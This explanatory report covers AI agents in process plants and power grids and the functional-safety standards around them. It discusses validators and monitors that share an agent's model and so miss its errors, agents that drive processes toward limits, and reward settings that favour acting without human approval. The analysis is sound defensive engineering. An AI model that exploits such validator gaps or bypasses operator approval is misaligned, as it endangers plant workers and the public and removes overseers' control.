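After further training on examples of events and the correct commands for them, GPT-4o answered all 100 cases correctly. Xia cautions that this kind of training needs representative data. Plants have few records of rare faults, so a perfect score on known kinds of exception is weak evidence that the model can handle new ones.

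### A model that may propose but not execute

In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) do not let the language model execute actions, because its output is partly random. It may name equipment that does not exist, propose something the plant cannot do or ignore a valve's limits. Conventional controllers keep running the plant, and the model only proposes changes for them. This also leaves the plant's existing layers of protection in place.

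The tutorial expresses this arrangement mathematically. The language model draws a proposal *a* from a probability distribution that depends on its prompt. A validator *V* then calculates a verdict:

z = V(x, a, K, M)

Here *x* is the state of the plant, *K* is the knowledge graph and *M* is a model of how the plant behaves. The software applies *a* only if *z* is "accept". Otherwise it adds the reason for the rejection to the prompt and resubmits it, until the permitted attempts run out and an engineered fallback takes over.

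This formula has no role for a person. Accepted proposals take effect automatically, so the language model is more than an adviser. In practice it can do anything the validator allows, and the rule's protection depends entirely on the validator.

The tutorial describes two kinds of validator. A symbolic validator checks whether the proposed state is reachable and whether the named equipment exists and suits that state. These checks take almost no time, so the software can retry many times. But they would accept a temperature that the cooling system cannot reach. A simulation-based validator copies the plant's current state into a digital twin and runs the proposal forward, which reveals such problems but takes longer.

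Owners also need to log every proposal with the information behind it and the verdict. They should use a fixed version of the language model and replay recorded faults whenever that version changes. Someone could hide instructions in text that the model reads, so the tutorial calls for an explicit boundary between office and plant networks. The largest cost is usually the knowledge graph, which staff must build for each plant and review wherever safety depends on it. The tutorial advises against using a language model at all where existing rules already cover the possible faults.

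### Assistants for grid operators

A power line that carries too much current overheats, and protective equipment may disconnect it. Its load then moves to other lines. Operators can sometimes prevent this through topology control, which means changing the connections inside substations to redirect power. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) notes that even a small test grid can have a large number of possible actions.

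The French transmission operator RTE and its partners launched a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network, in which agents try to keep a simulated grid running. A team from the technology company Baidu won a 2020 round without any expertise in power systems. According to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), the organisers' retrospective, the competition showed that an agent could find previously unknown flexibility in a grid. The organisers still wanted assistants for operators, not a fully autonomous system.

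They therefore changed the scoring in 2021 so that an agent also had to warn the operator at the right time. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the grid had three areas and that an alarm for the correct one earned more points. An "attention budget" discouraged agents from raising alarms constantly.

The two best agents in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 scenarios. Each failed in eight, and seven of those were the same for both. If the failures had been unrelated, the expected overlap would have been about 2.7 scenarios (8 × 8 ÷ 24). A second agent would therefore have made a poor backup for the first. Some scenarios may be hard for any agent, but the result is a reason not to count two learned controllers as two separate protections.

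More recent work has not settled how reliable these agents are. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that they still fail in a significant fraction of scenarios, but the assessment it cites dates from 2022. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which several agents control different parts of a grid.

#### The operator's role in AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET, a European project running from October 2023 to March 2027, develops AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a report from CORDIS (the European Commission's research results service), covers the project up to September 2025. It describes three arrangements: full human control, "co-learning" between people and AI, and full control by a trustworthy AI.

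The agents in the grid tools suggest actions to operators, who remain in charge. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), a presentation by the project's coordinator, states that humans remain accountable. A separate function tries to predict when an agent is about to fail, which would give operators time to prepare, but only if the function recognises conditions that the agent cannot handle. The partners planned to install the combined software on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. LF Energy's *AINETUS*, the page of the open-source project that continues this work, still classes it as a "sandbox" project and advises grid companies to validate agents in simulation before using them.

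The results so far are mostly technical. CORDIS reports that an agent trained by imitation outperformed others trained by trial and reward, and that the project has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios. The project also has procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust, but the report gives no results from operators, so there is little evidence yet on whether these assistants lead to better decisions.

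A tool called GridOptions has reached a control room of the transmission operator TenneT. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in such a control room. GridOptions shows evidence for and against several options instead of giving one recommendation to accept or reject, which is meant to keep operators from relying on the software too much or too little. Comparing the options takes more effort, though, and operators may not have time for it in an emergency. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, consider the tool's help one-way and argue that operator and software should refine a solution together.

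### An agent that restarts equipment

Intruders on a plant's network may leave traces in its traffic before they interfere with the process. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an agent to act on such traces. The plant was a software replica of a small network, with three supervisory computers and two PLCs that controlled two water tanks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, drew wider attention to the work in September 2026.

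Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of data packets, which show how much traffic is moving between parts of the network. It can restart one computer, restart the process at one tank, restart everything, or do nothing. A restart also changes the equipment's credentials and network address to shut out an intruder, and can briefly interrupt operations.

The agent can never be sure that there is an intruder, because ordinary work also produces traffic. The best version keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them as new counts arrive. If an intruder controls a computer in 150 of those guesses, the agent estimates a 30% probability of an intrusion. This version did better than a simple threshold rule in simulation, and on the replica it did nearly as well as an agent that could see the true state of the network.

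But Pogorelec points out that the guesses depend on a model of how the attacker behaves. Le and Stadler trained and tested the agent against the same three attack strategies, and did not study whether it would work against other strategies or on a different network.

#### A wrong restart and a missed intrusion

The agent learned to keep its running penalty total as low as possible. Restarting a computer adds 2 points, restarting a tank process adds 3 and restarting everything adds 12. A tank that an attacker has tampered with adds 10 points every 30-second step until the agent restarts it. An intruder's advance through the computers adds smaller penalties, up to 3.5 points per step for each computer.

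Suppose the agent puts the probability of tampering at *p*. Leaving the tank alone for *n* steps costs 10*np* points on average, and restarting it costs 3. Ignoring repeat attacks and any clearer evidence that might arrive later, a restart is worthwhile when:

p > 3 / (10n)

If the alternative is to wait one step, the agent should restart the tank whenever the probability of tampering is above 30%. If tampering might otherwise go unnoticed for ten steps (five minutes), the threshold falls to 3%. At a probability just above 3%, about 97 restarts in 100 would interrupt a healthy process. The penalties also favour acting without human approval, since waiting two minutes for approval during a real attack adds 40 points.

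Le and Stadler chose the numbers to give priority to the physical process and did not derive them from measured losses. Different numbers would change the agent's behaviour. For example, if the penalty for a process restart were more than 10 points, the threshold rule would never trigger one, even when tampering was certain.

Even with better numbers, the model would still treat a tank as either working or corrupted, and a restart as an immediate repair that always works and always carries the same 3-point penalty. It leaves out water level, pressure and temperature, so the agent cannot tell a good moment for a restart from a dangerous one, such as when a reactor needs continuous cooling. A missed intrusion can also do damage that a restart cannot undo. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety, and plan to add safety constraints in tests with an industrial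 partner.

### What simulation can show about a real plant

Training the intrusion agent took 500 rounds of 100 simulated episodes, each with 100 steps. At 30 seconds a step, that would take almost five years on a real network under constant attack, but it took about an hour in the simulator. Simulation also lets engineers repeat a rare fault under identical conditions, compare two controllers without risk to anyone, and rule out agents that are not ready for the plant.

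Success in simulation is weaker evidence. Le and Stadler's best agent did worse on the replica, which was also software, than in the simpler simulation where it was trained. In the heater experiment, even the PID controller's average error was 3.6 times as large on the real heaters as on their digital twin. That experiment used two small heaters on a bench, and a model of a full plant can be wrong in far more ways. Vyas and colleagues accept that a digital twin can test a proposal only against faults already modelled. They add that sensor noise or a mismatch between model and plant would require a validator that allows for uncertainty.

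In the reactor software published with the tutorial, the same simulation serves as both the plant and the validator's digital twin, so the validator's forecast cannot be wrong because of a mismatch between the two, as it could be on a real site. Success rates from this kind of test show whether the language model can find a proposal that passes the check, but not whether the check would stop a harmful proposal in a real plant.

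#### Is the validator an independent check?

A validator that shares the agent's plant model can catch the language model's reasoning errors, such as an unnecessary pump or an invented valve, but not errors in the information they share. In the tutorial's design, the knowledge graph *K* supplies both the prompt and the validator. If *K* gives the wrong limit for a vessel, the language model may propose an unsafe pressure and the validator will approve it. A wrong diagnosis has the same effect. If the monitoring software reports deposits when the real fault is a stuck valve, the agent proposes a remedy for deposits, and the digital twin, which also simulates deposits, confirms that it works.

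Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent protections at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of an agent's proposals are harmful and the validator misses 5% of those. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the harm, 0.25% of all proposals are harmful and get through. If instead half of the harmful proposals come from an error in the shared model, and the validator misses all of these and 5% of the rest, the figure rises to about 2.6%, roughly ten times as high.

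Power-grid researchers often check an agent's proposals with a solver, a program that calculates power flows from physical laws. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) finds that this is becoming a central design principle. A solver is a stronger check than a second language model because physical laws do not depend on what the agent has learned. However, the solver still needs data on which lines are in service and how much power they carry. If those data come from the same faulty source the agent uses, the solver's answer can be wrong even when its calculations are correct.

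The tutorial also recommends monitoring slow actions as they take effect and comparing the real readings with the forecast. Because the readings come from the plant itself, they can reveal that the shared model is wrong, provided that the sensors are right and there is still time to stop. A safety instrumented system with its own sensors is even more independent because it does not need the knowledge graph or the digital twin.

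## What functional-safety standards require of a controller that may fail

Process plants have relied on fallible controllers for decades, and engineers have standard methods for protecting people when one fails. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards. IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Engineers who follow these standards estimate how often the ordinary controller will fail dangerously and put enough protection outside it to make the remaining risk tolerable, so they do not need to show that the controller is always right.

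This approach suits a learning agent, whose mistakes are hard to predict. But the calculations depend on how often the protection has to act and whether it is independent of the controller, and an agent can change both.

### From a hazard to a safety function

*AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) presents the work under IEC 61511 as a life cycle that runs from hazard assessment through design, installation and operation to decommissioning. The assessment is often a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team examines each part of the process using guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". For the example reactor, "no cooling" leads to overheating and perhaps a burst vessel. If a learning agent controlled the reactor, the team would also have to consider unusual settings that the agent is free to choose, such as running the reactor cold.

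The next step is to reduce the risk. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), summarises the order of preference in IEC 61508. Designers should first remove the hazard if they can, for example by using a less reactive chemical. Their second choice, which includes functional safety, is to add guards and protective devices, and their last is to give users information.

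Several layers may protect against the same hazard. On the reactor, the temperature loop normally prevents overheating. If it fails, an alarm gives an operator the chance to act. The safety instrumented system (SIS) closes the feed valve at 110 °C, and a relief valve releases the pressure if the SIS fails too. Engineers estimate how often the temperature loop fails and how much each later layer reduces the chance of an accident. They can multiply these figures only if the layers are independent.

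#### How much credit ordinary control can earn

IEC 61511 limits how much risk reduction a plant may credit to its basic process control system, unless that system itself meets the standard. A protective function in the control system, such as an automatic cut in the feed, may count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. At most two such functions may count. If the control system caused the problem, only one may count, and it must be independent of the part that failed. Engineers must also assume that the control system fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours on average, or about once every 11 years.

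These limits apply to an agent in the ordinary control layer however well it performs. The four years without model-related problems at the Yokkaichi distillation column are too short a record to support a lower failure rate. Ruling out a rate above 0.09 a year with 95% confidence would take about 34 years without a failure (3 ÷ 0.0876). A check that keeps the agent's set point between 75 and 85 °C can be credited with the tenfold reduction at most. If the check runs inside the agent's own software, it may fail along with the agent and should get no credit.

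#### What the safety system has to supply

The safety instrumented system (SIS) must provide whatever risk reduction the other layers cannot. Each of its safety functions deals with a specific hazardous event, and engineers write down what the function must detect, what it must do and how quickly.

IEC 61511 requires enough separation between the safety instrumented system (SIS) and the ordinary control system to keep a fault in one from disabling the other. The two systems may still share a component, such as a thermometer, if an analysis shows that the risk is acceptable.

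### Integrity levels and proof tests

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average chance that a safety function fails when it has to act. Engineers use the PFD to assign the function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. For functions that have to act more than once a year, they use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

| Level | PFD, up to one demand a year | Dangerous failures per hour, above one demand a year |
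|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A safety valve may stand open for years and seize without anyone noticing. Staff therefore carry out proof tests, in which they operate the safety function to reveal hidden faults. If hidden dangerous faults occur at a constant rate λ and staff test at intervals of *T*, the chance that the function has failed rises from zero just after a test to about λ*T* just before the next one. The average is:

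PFD ≈ λT / 2

With 0.01 hidden faults a year and a yearly test, the PFD is 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. If the plant tests only every two years, the PFD doubles to 0.01 and the function drops to SIL 1, even though the equipment is unchanged. The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault, but a test that checks the logic unit without moving the valve will not find a seized valve.

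This arithmetic works for hardware that fails at random. But a programming error produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur, so for software IEC 61508 prescribes methods of specification, programming and testing that become stricter at each higher SIL, instead of a measured failure rate. According to IEC, the next edition of the standard distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function needs and its "systematic capability", which describes how well its developers have guarded against such errors.

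### How an agent can raise the accident rate

Suppose that failures of ordinary control on the reactor create 0.1 demands a year, or one in ten years, and that the safety function has a PFD of 0.005. These figures, like the others in this example, are illustrative. The frequency with which the reactor overheats and the safety function fails to stop it is:

hazard frequency = demand rate × PFD = 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year

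A relief valve that is needed once in 2,000 years and fails once in a hundred demands would reduce the frequency of a burst vessel to once in 200,000 years.

The owner then installs an agent that saves energy by working closer to the temperature limit, and demands rise to one a year. The hazard frequency becomes 1 × 0.005 = 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years. The safety function is as reliable as before, but it is needed ten times as often. Restoring the old hazard frequency would require a PFD of 0.0005, which is in the SIL 3 band.

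An agent that minimises cost has an incentive to move towards a limit. In the commercial building trials, the agent set one chiller so that the master thermometer read exactly the permitted maximum. An agent could also make the process steadier and reduce the number of demands, but engineers could claim little of this benefit because the original 0.1 demands a year is already close to the lowest rate that IEC 61511 lets them assume for failures of ordinary control.

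#### Reaching SIL 3 with a second channel

One way to lower the PFD is to install a second set of sensors, logic and valves, either of which can stop the feed. If the two channels failed independently, the chance that both had failed would average λ²*T*²/3, or about 0.00003. But some causes affect both, such as a technician who miscalibrates both thermometers. Engineers use β for the fraction of faults that disable both channels together:

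PFD ≈ β · λT/2 + ((1 − β)λT)² / 3

If β is 5%, the PFD is about 0.00028, which is below the reactor's limit of 0.0005. If β is 10%, the PFD is about 0.00053, slightly above the limit, so the second channel is not enough. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared causes. IEC lists requirements on common-cause failures among the changes in the new edition of IEC 61508's hardware part.

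#### Counting the demands

IEC 61511 requires owners to compare the actual number of demands with the number they assumed when they set the SIL. This lets them monitor an agent without understanding how it works. If demands arrive at random at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of two or more in a year is about 0.5%. A second demand within a year of installing the agent would therefore be good reason to suspend it and investigate.

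A year without a demand is weaker evidence, because even if the agent has raised the demand rate to one a year, there is still a 37% chance of no demand in the first year. Staff could also count near misses, such as the reactor passing 100 °C. These happen more often than demands, so a change would show up sooner.

### When the demand and the failure have the same cause

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD assumes that the safety function is no more likely to have failed when a demand arrives than at any other time. A common-cause failure breaks this assumption. Suppose the agent and the SIS use the same thermometer, which reads 40 °C too low. The agent reduces the cooling to bring the reading back to 80 °C, which makes the reactor far too hot, and the SIS does not intervene because the reading is normal. A loss of power or an intruder on a shared network could have a similar effect. Safety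 systems have failed in real incidents, including at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005 and in the Triton attack of 2017.

If a fraction *c* of demands arrives with the safety function already disabled by the same cause, the hazard frequency is:

demand rate × [(1 − c) × PFD + c]

With the original 0.1 demands a year and a *c* of 2%, the shared cause alone adds 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 accidents a year, four times the original 0.0005. The other 98% of demands add 0.00049, so the total is about 0.0025 accidents a year, or one every 400 years.

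Buying more reliable equipment would barely help, because even with a SIL 3 function and a PFD of 0.0005, the total would still be about 0.002. A separate thermometer of a different make might reduce *c*, and would then help more than a better valve. Engineers at a plant that sees one demand in ten years will never be able to measure *c*, so they have to search for shared sensors, power supplies, networks, software and maintenance staff, and remove the links they can.

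### More than one demand a year

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD also becomes misleading when demands are frequent. Suppose the agent causes ten demands a year on the same safety function, which has 0.01 hidden faults a year and a yearly test. The multiplication gives 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 accidents a year. But the function fails only 0.01 times a year, and each failure can lead to at most one accident if staff repair the function after the accident. When demands are frequent, one usually arrives between a fault and the next proof test, so the accident rate approaches the function's failure rate. For this reason, the standards use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead of the PFD when there is more than one demand a year.

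The reactor's safety function has 0.01 faults a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. The function met SIL 2 when it had to act once in ten years, but it meets only SIL 1 now that the agent triggers it more than once a year. Exactly one demand a year still counts as low demand. Even at that rate, the multiplication's result of 0.005 accidents a year is slightly pessimistic, because a fuller calculation gives about 0.0037 if demands arrive at random.

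An owner who cannot predict how an agent will affect the rate of demands on the safety function could design for the worst case. If accidents must stay below 0.0005 a year however many demands the agent causes, the safety function may fail no more than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which requires SIL 3. Each demand would still stop production, and frequent use might wear out the valve.

### What counts as a change

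IEC 61511 requires an analysis of how a proposed change to the safety instrumented system would affect safety, and authorisation before the work begins. Engineers then return to the earliest life-cycle stage the change affects. A new valve may need fresh reliability calculations and tests, while a new chemical may require another hazard assessment.

An agent in the ordinary control layer makes this harder to apply, because it can change the demand rate while the SIS stays the same. If the plant retrains the agent every month, the demand rate assumed for the SIL may become wrong without anyone filing a change to the safety system. The plant's wider change procedure therefore needs to treat a new version of the agent, or a wider range of permitted set points, as a possible change in the demand rate. This is an inference from how the calculation works, since IEC 61511 does not set rules for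 learned models.

### TR 5469 and the role of the AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469 fills some of this gap. It distinguishes three uses of AI: AI inside a safety function, non-AI safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI tools that help to design safety functions. The agents in cooling plants and at Yokkaichi control equipment, so the second use applies to them. A technical report gives guidance, not binding requirements, but Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts may treat such a document as evidence of accepted professional practice.

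*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical Indian edition published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, gives an example of how to classify AI by its role. The reactor examples in the table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Reactor example | Learning after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, with automated decisions possible | A neural network that decides when to close the feed valve | No |
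| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, without automated decisions | A model that checks the safety thermometer for faults | No |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that drafts the shutdown logic | No |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps to design a safety display | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An agent that changes the temperature set point | No |
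| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A delivery planner on isolated hardware | Possible |

TR 5469's example for level C is AI that increases or decreases the demand rate on a safety system. Most agents that control a hazardous process therefore seem to belong at level C, even if they have no connection to the SIS. Separate hardware alone does not put an agent at level D, because an agent that overheats a reactor still creates a demand on the SIS.

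The classification allows continuous learning only at level D. Periodic retraining may still be possible at level C if engineers treat each version as a new development and approve it before installation. An agent like the one in the building trials, which explored at random on the working plant and retrained every day, would be hard to fit into level C if it controlled a chemical reactor. TR 5469 also warns about random exploration by a system that controls process parameters while connected to a dangerous process.

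#### Three classes of technology

The classification also depends on how well engineers can assure the technology. Class I covers AI that they can develop and review with existing safety standards. A simple linear function might qualify, because an engineer can understand and check its parameters. For class II, existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can show that the AI has the necessary properties. For class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

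One product can contain elements from different classes. The software library that runs a neural network's calculations may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

For class III, TR 5469 offers no accepted method at any level from A1 to C. It therefore treats an opaque agent that only affects the demand rate the same as one inside the SIS. That seems too strict, because engineers can calculate the effect of a higher demand rate and size the SIS for the worst case. Such a design might count as enough control over the agent's behaviour to justify level D, but an assessor would have to accept the argument.

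#### Protection around an AI controller

TR 5469 favours an architecture that can tolerate a failure over one that relies only on improving the AI. It describes three options. Designers can add a simpler back-up without AI, such as another controller or a switch that turns off the power, limit the agent's actions to a safe range, or have several models vote. They can also combine these options. The control engineers at Yokkaichi and in the building trials had adopted versions of the first two before TR 5469 appeared.

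A back-up needs a monitor to trigger it. One kind checks whether the agent's inputs resemble its training data. Separate limits on temperature, pressure and flow are unlikely to reveal gaps in that data, since each value may be normal while the combination is new. Another kind checks whether the agent's outputs, or the state of the process, stay within a safe region. The monitor may itself use AI, but designers must then justify its independence from the agent. They also cannot rely on the model's own confidence, because it may be high when the model is wrong.

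A fixed range of actions is simple to enforce, but it can be so narrow that the agent just follows the limits and brings no benefit. Enforcing the limits can also come too late, because a process does not respond at once. Suppose the reactor vessel can withstand 125 °C, its temperature can rise by 2 °C a minute, and it goes on rising for five minutes after the feed valve receives the command to close. The command must then be sent at 115 °C or below. For more complicated cases, TR 5469 suggests barrier functions, a method from control theory. Engineers use a model of the process to calculate the states from which it can still stay within safe limits, and a conventional controller takes over before the process leaves those states.

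Voting offers less protection if the models make the same mistakes, as the two leading power-grid agents did when they failed in seven of the same scenarios. TR 5469 recommends varying the training data, sensors, hardware, development teams and AI technology. A person can also act as supervisor, but TR 5469 cautions that this sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, an automated car slows down for ice that the driver does not see, and the driver takes over because the car seems too cautious.

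#### Does the guidance cover a controller?

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 does not fit adaptive control, in which a neural network modifies the commands that move a machine. NASA tested this kind of control in the early 2000s on a modified F-15 whose network kept adapting in flight. In Ladkin's reading, TR 5469 assumes that the AI is a store of knowledge that ordinary software consults to make a prediction. An adaptive controller instead sends commands, and wrong commands can cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that any protection has to be placed between the controller and the actuators.

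The objection is only partly convincing. The passage Ladkin quotes, on "an algorithm and a model", differs from the text in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, which describes a model and its parameters. That edition also shows a safety function limiting a controller's output before it takes effect, which is where Ladkin wants the protection. But Ladkin is right that this leaves the reliability of the controller unresolved. A process plant can avoid part of this problem by giving its safety instrumented system a separate valve, because the system can then stop the feed whatever command the agent sends to the ordinary valve.

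### Where the new standards stand

Binding requirements are still being drafted. BSI, the British standards body, says a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is needed because existing general standards do not comprehensively address AI in safety-critical systems. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute, describes the first part as a set of requirements for use alongside other functional-safety standards. The third part will contain examples. ISO/IEC closed the vote and comment period on its committee draft on 11 April 2026, and several stages normally follow before publication.

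IEC 61508 is being revised, and the final votes on its general and hardware parts closed on 13 November 2026. In June, IEC had registered the final draft of the software part for approval. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. Until it appears, the 2010 edition remains current.

The new edition of IEC 61508 will mention AI. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by KAN (the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation) before TR 5469 appeared, had found no usable information on AI in the standard and no plans to add any. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a draft of the revised general part, includes class I software but allows class II only in combination with TS 22440. If IEC publishes its revision before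 TS 22440, the rules for class II will refer to an unfinished document.

The draft does not extend this approval to class III software, but it allows engineers to apply a SIL to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore sell a SIL 3 processor that runs a class III neural network. The processor's rating would be genuine, but it would not show that the network makes the right decision, so a buyer should also ask for evidence on the software.

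### The dispute over AI inside a safety function

The argument for putting AI inside a safety function is that it might detect dangers that a fixed threshold misses. For example, unreacted chemicals can build up in a reactor that runs too cold, and closing the feed valve at 110 °C may then be too late. A model trained on many simulated faults might recognise the build-up earlier from the pattern of feed, cooling and temperature.

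This benefit could be large. Suppose that 10% of the reactor's 0.1 demands a year are of a kind that the threshold catches too late. With a PFD of 0.005 for the rest, there are about 0.0105 accidents a year, nearly all from that 10%. Improving the conventional function from SIL 2 to SIL 3 would reduce the total by only about 4%. A learned detector that caught half of the demands of this kind in time would reduce it by almost half.

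In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the automation company Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to defend that decision after an accident. Kindermann thinks engineers might one day have to defend not using AI instead, but notes that people disagree about whether that day will ever come or has already come for some simpler applications.

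#### No accepted failure rate

The first objection concerns the probability of failure on demand (PFD). Engineers can estimate it for a new valve from the failure records of many similar valves, but TR 5469 states that there is no hard upper limit on the error rate of a trained network with many inputs. Statistics can give only a confidence interval, and only if the test data resemble the network's operating conditions. Ladkin calls the use of statistical methods to evaluate safety software controversial, and notes that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle software whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse.

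Even if assessors accepted a statistical argument, it would need a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a network misses no more than 0.5% of demands, engineers need about 600 independent test demands with no misses (3 ÷ 0.005). For a PFD of 0.0005 they need about 6,000. The reactor has only one real demand in ten years, so nearly all of the tests must come from a simulator. TR 5469 advises testers to include rare but severe events more often than they really occur, but this helps only with events that somebody has thought of.

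Proof tests would not detect drift, because they find equipment that has stopped working since the last test, and a frozen network gives the same answer to the same test case every year. Staff would need new test cases that reflect the current plant, as well as continuous monitoring of the network's inputs and outputs.

#### Approval that lapses

Each retraining creates a new network that needs approval. ISO/IEC warn that continuous improvement undermines earlier verification, because the function moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. The 600 test demands counted only for the old version, so a new version needs its own. If engineers have adjusted the network to pass the old cases, reusing those cases is no longer a fair test.

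Myklebust and colleagues expect AI to become part of a safety instrumented function only "in rare cases". They list the extra work this would involve: analysis of the AI's risks, data preparation, training, validation, drift monitoring, and decisions about retraining. Existing functional-safety standards do not cover these phases. In the EU, an AI safety component in critical infrastructure can also be subject to legal duties for high-risk systems.

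#### Adding a detector without relying on it

Engineers can get some of the benefit without putting a neural network in the safety function. They may be able to estimate the amount of unreacted chemical from the feed rate and the heat the jacket removes, using a formula they can check. TR 5469 also suggests that people can sometimes extract knowledge from a trained model and write it as conventional software. Engineers might therefore use a learned model to find a warning sign during design, and the SIS could then check for that sign with an ordinary rule.

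Where no such rule exists, the safest way to use a learned detector is to add it to the threshold. Either one can close the feed valve, and the plant claims no risk reduction from the detector when it sets the SIL. TR 5469 covers this under level C, which includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. If the detector misses a danger, the reactor is no worse off than it was with the threshold alone. Any danger the detector missed would add to the plant's risk if it replaced the threshold, including dangers the threshold used to catch.

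Adding the detector can still cause problems. False alarms would stop the reactor, and an unnecessary shutdown can be hazardous in some processes, so the team has to assess the effects of a mistaken valve closure as well as a missed one. Operators might also pay less attention to the temperature if they trust the detector. Because both systems act on the same valve, engineers must show that no output from the detector, including a frozen or missing one, can hold the valve open or delay the threshold system's command to close it.

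## When the independent safety system failed: Buncefield 2005 and Triton 2017

The Buncefield fuel depot in England and the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia both had safety equipment designed to work independently of the equipment running the process. At Buncefield, a switch that should have stopped a tank from overfilling failed, and the escaping petrol exploded on 11 December 2005. At Petro Rabigh, intruders installed malicious software, now known as Triton, on the safety controllers in 2017. Neither case involved a learning agent, but a plant that lets an agent run a hazardous process relies on this kind of equipment to catch the agent's mistakes. Its owners need to know how the equipment can fail unnoticed.

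### The gauge on Tank 912

Buncefield, in Hemel Hempstead, was the fifth largest fuel distribution site in the UK. Three pipelines supplied its tanks, and most of the fuel left by road tanker. The Competent Authority, made up of the safety and environmental regulators for major industrial hazards, published the fullest account of the accident's causes, *Buncefield*, in 2011, after the criminal trials.

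On the evening of Saturday 10 December, petrol began flowing into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. A gauge sent the fuel level to a screen in the control room. At 03:05 the reading stopped rising, but the tank kept filling. The system had three high-level alarms set at different levels, but none of them sounded because all three used the reading from the stuck gauge.

The tank was full by 05:37, and petrol began to spill from vents in the roof. There was no wind, and the vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed it and alerted the staff. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which started a pump for firefighting water. A spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then more than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped.

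The fire lasted five days and engulfed more than 20 tanks. Nobody died, but the Competent Authority thought the harm might have been worse if the explosion had not happened early on a Sunday, when the nearby industrial estate was quiet. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *The Buncefield Incident* (2008) gives an early count of 43 people injured, none seriously, but the regulators wrote in 2011 that some people had not fully recovered. About 2,000 people had to leave the area, and the explosion and fire destroyed the premises of 20 businesses.

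#### Fourteen earlier faults

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned from maintenance on 31 August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called in the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Nobody established why it kept sticking. The supervisors logged only some of the faults, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened. Because the gauge worked again after each fix, each fault could seem minor.

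The supervisors had only one screen for the tank gauges and could see only one tank in full at a time. On the night of the accident, the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. The supervisors usually relied on the alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full, and some also used a small alarm clock as a reminder.

Comparing the tank's level with the flow into it would have exposed the fault. The pipeline was delivering about 550 cubic metres an hour until shortly before the explosion. At that rate, Tank 912 gained about 1,400 cubic metres between 03:05 and 05:37, nearly a quarter of its capacity, while the screen showed no change. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data did not match, but the site did not have one. The supervisors couldn't easily make the comparison themselves, because they had no direct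 reading of the flow in this pipeline, which staff elsewhere controlled. Nobody told them when the flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour.

### The switch that should have closed the valves

Tank 912 also had an independent high-level switch, which did not use the gauge and was set above all three alarms. If the tank's floating lid rose far enough to lift a weight, the switch should have sounded its own alarm and automatically closed valves on the incoming pipelines.

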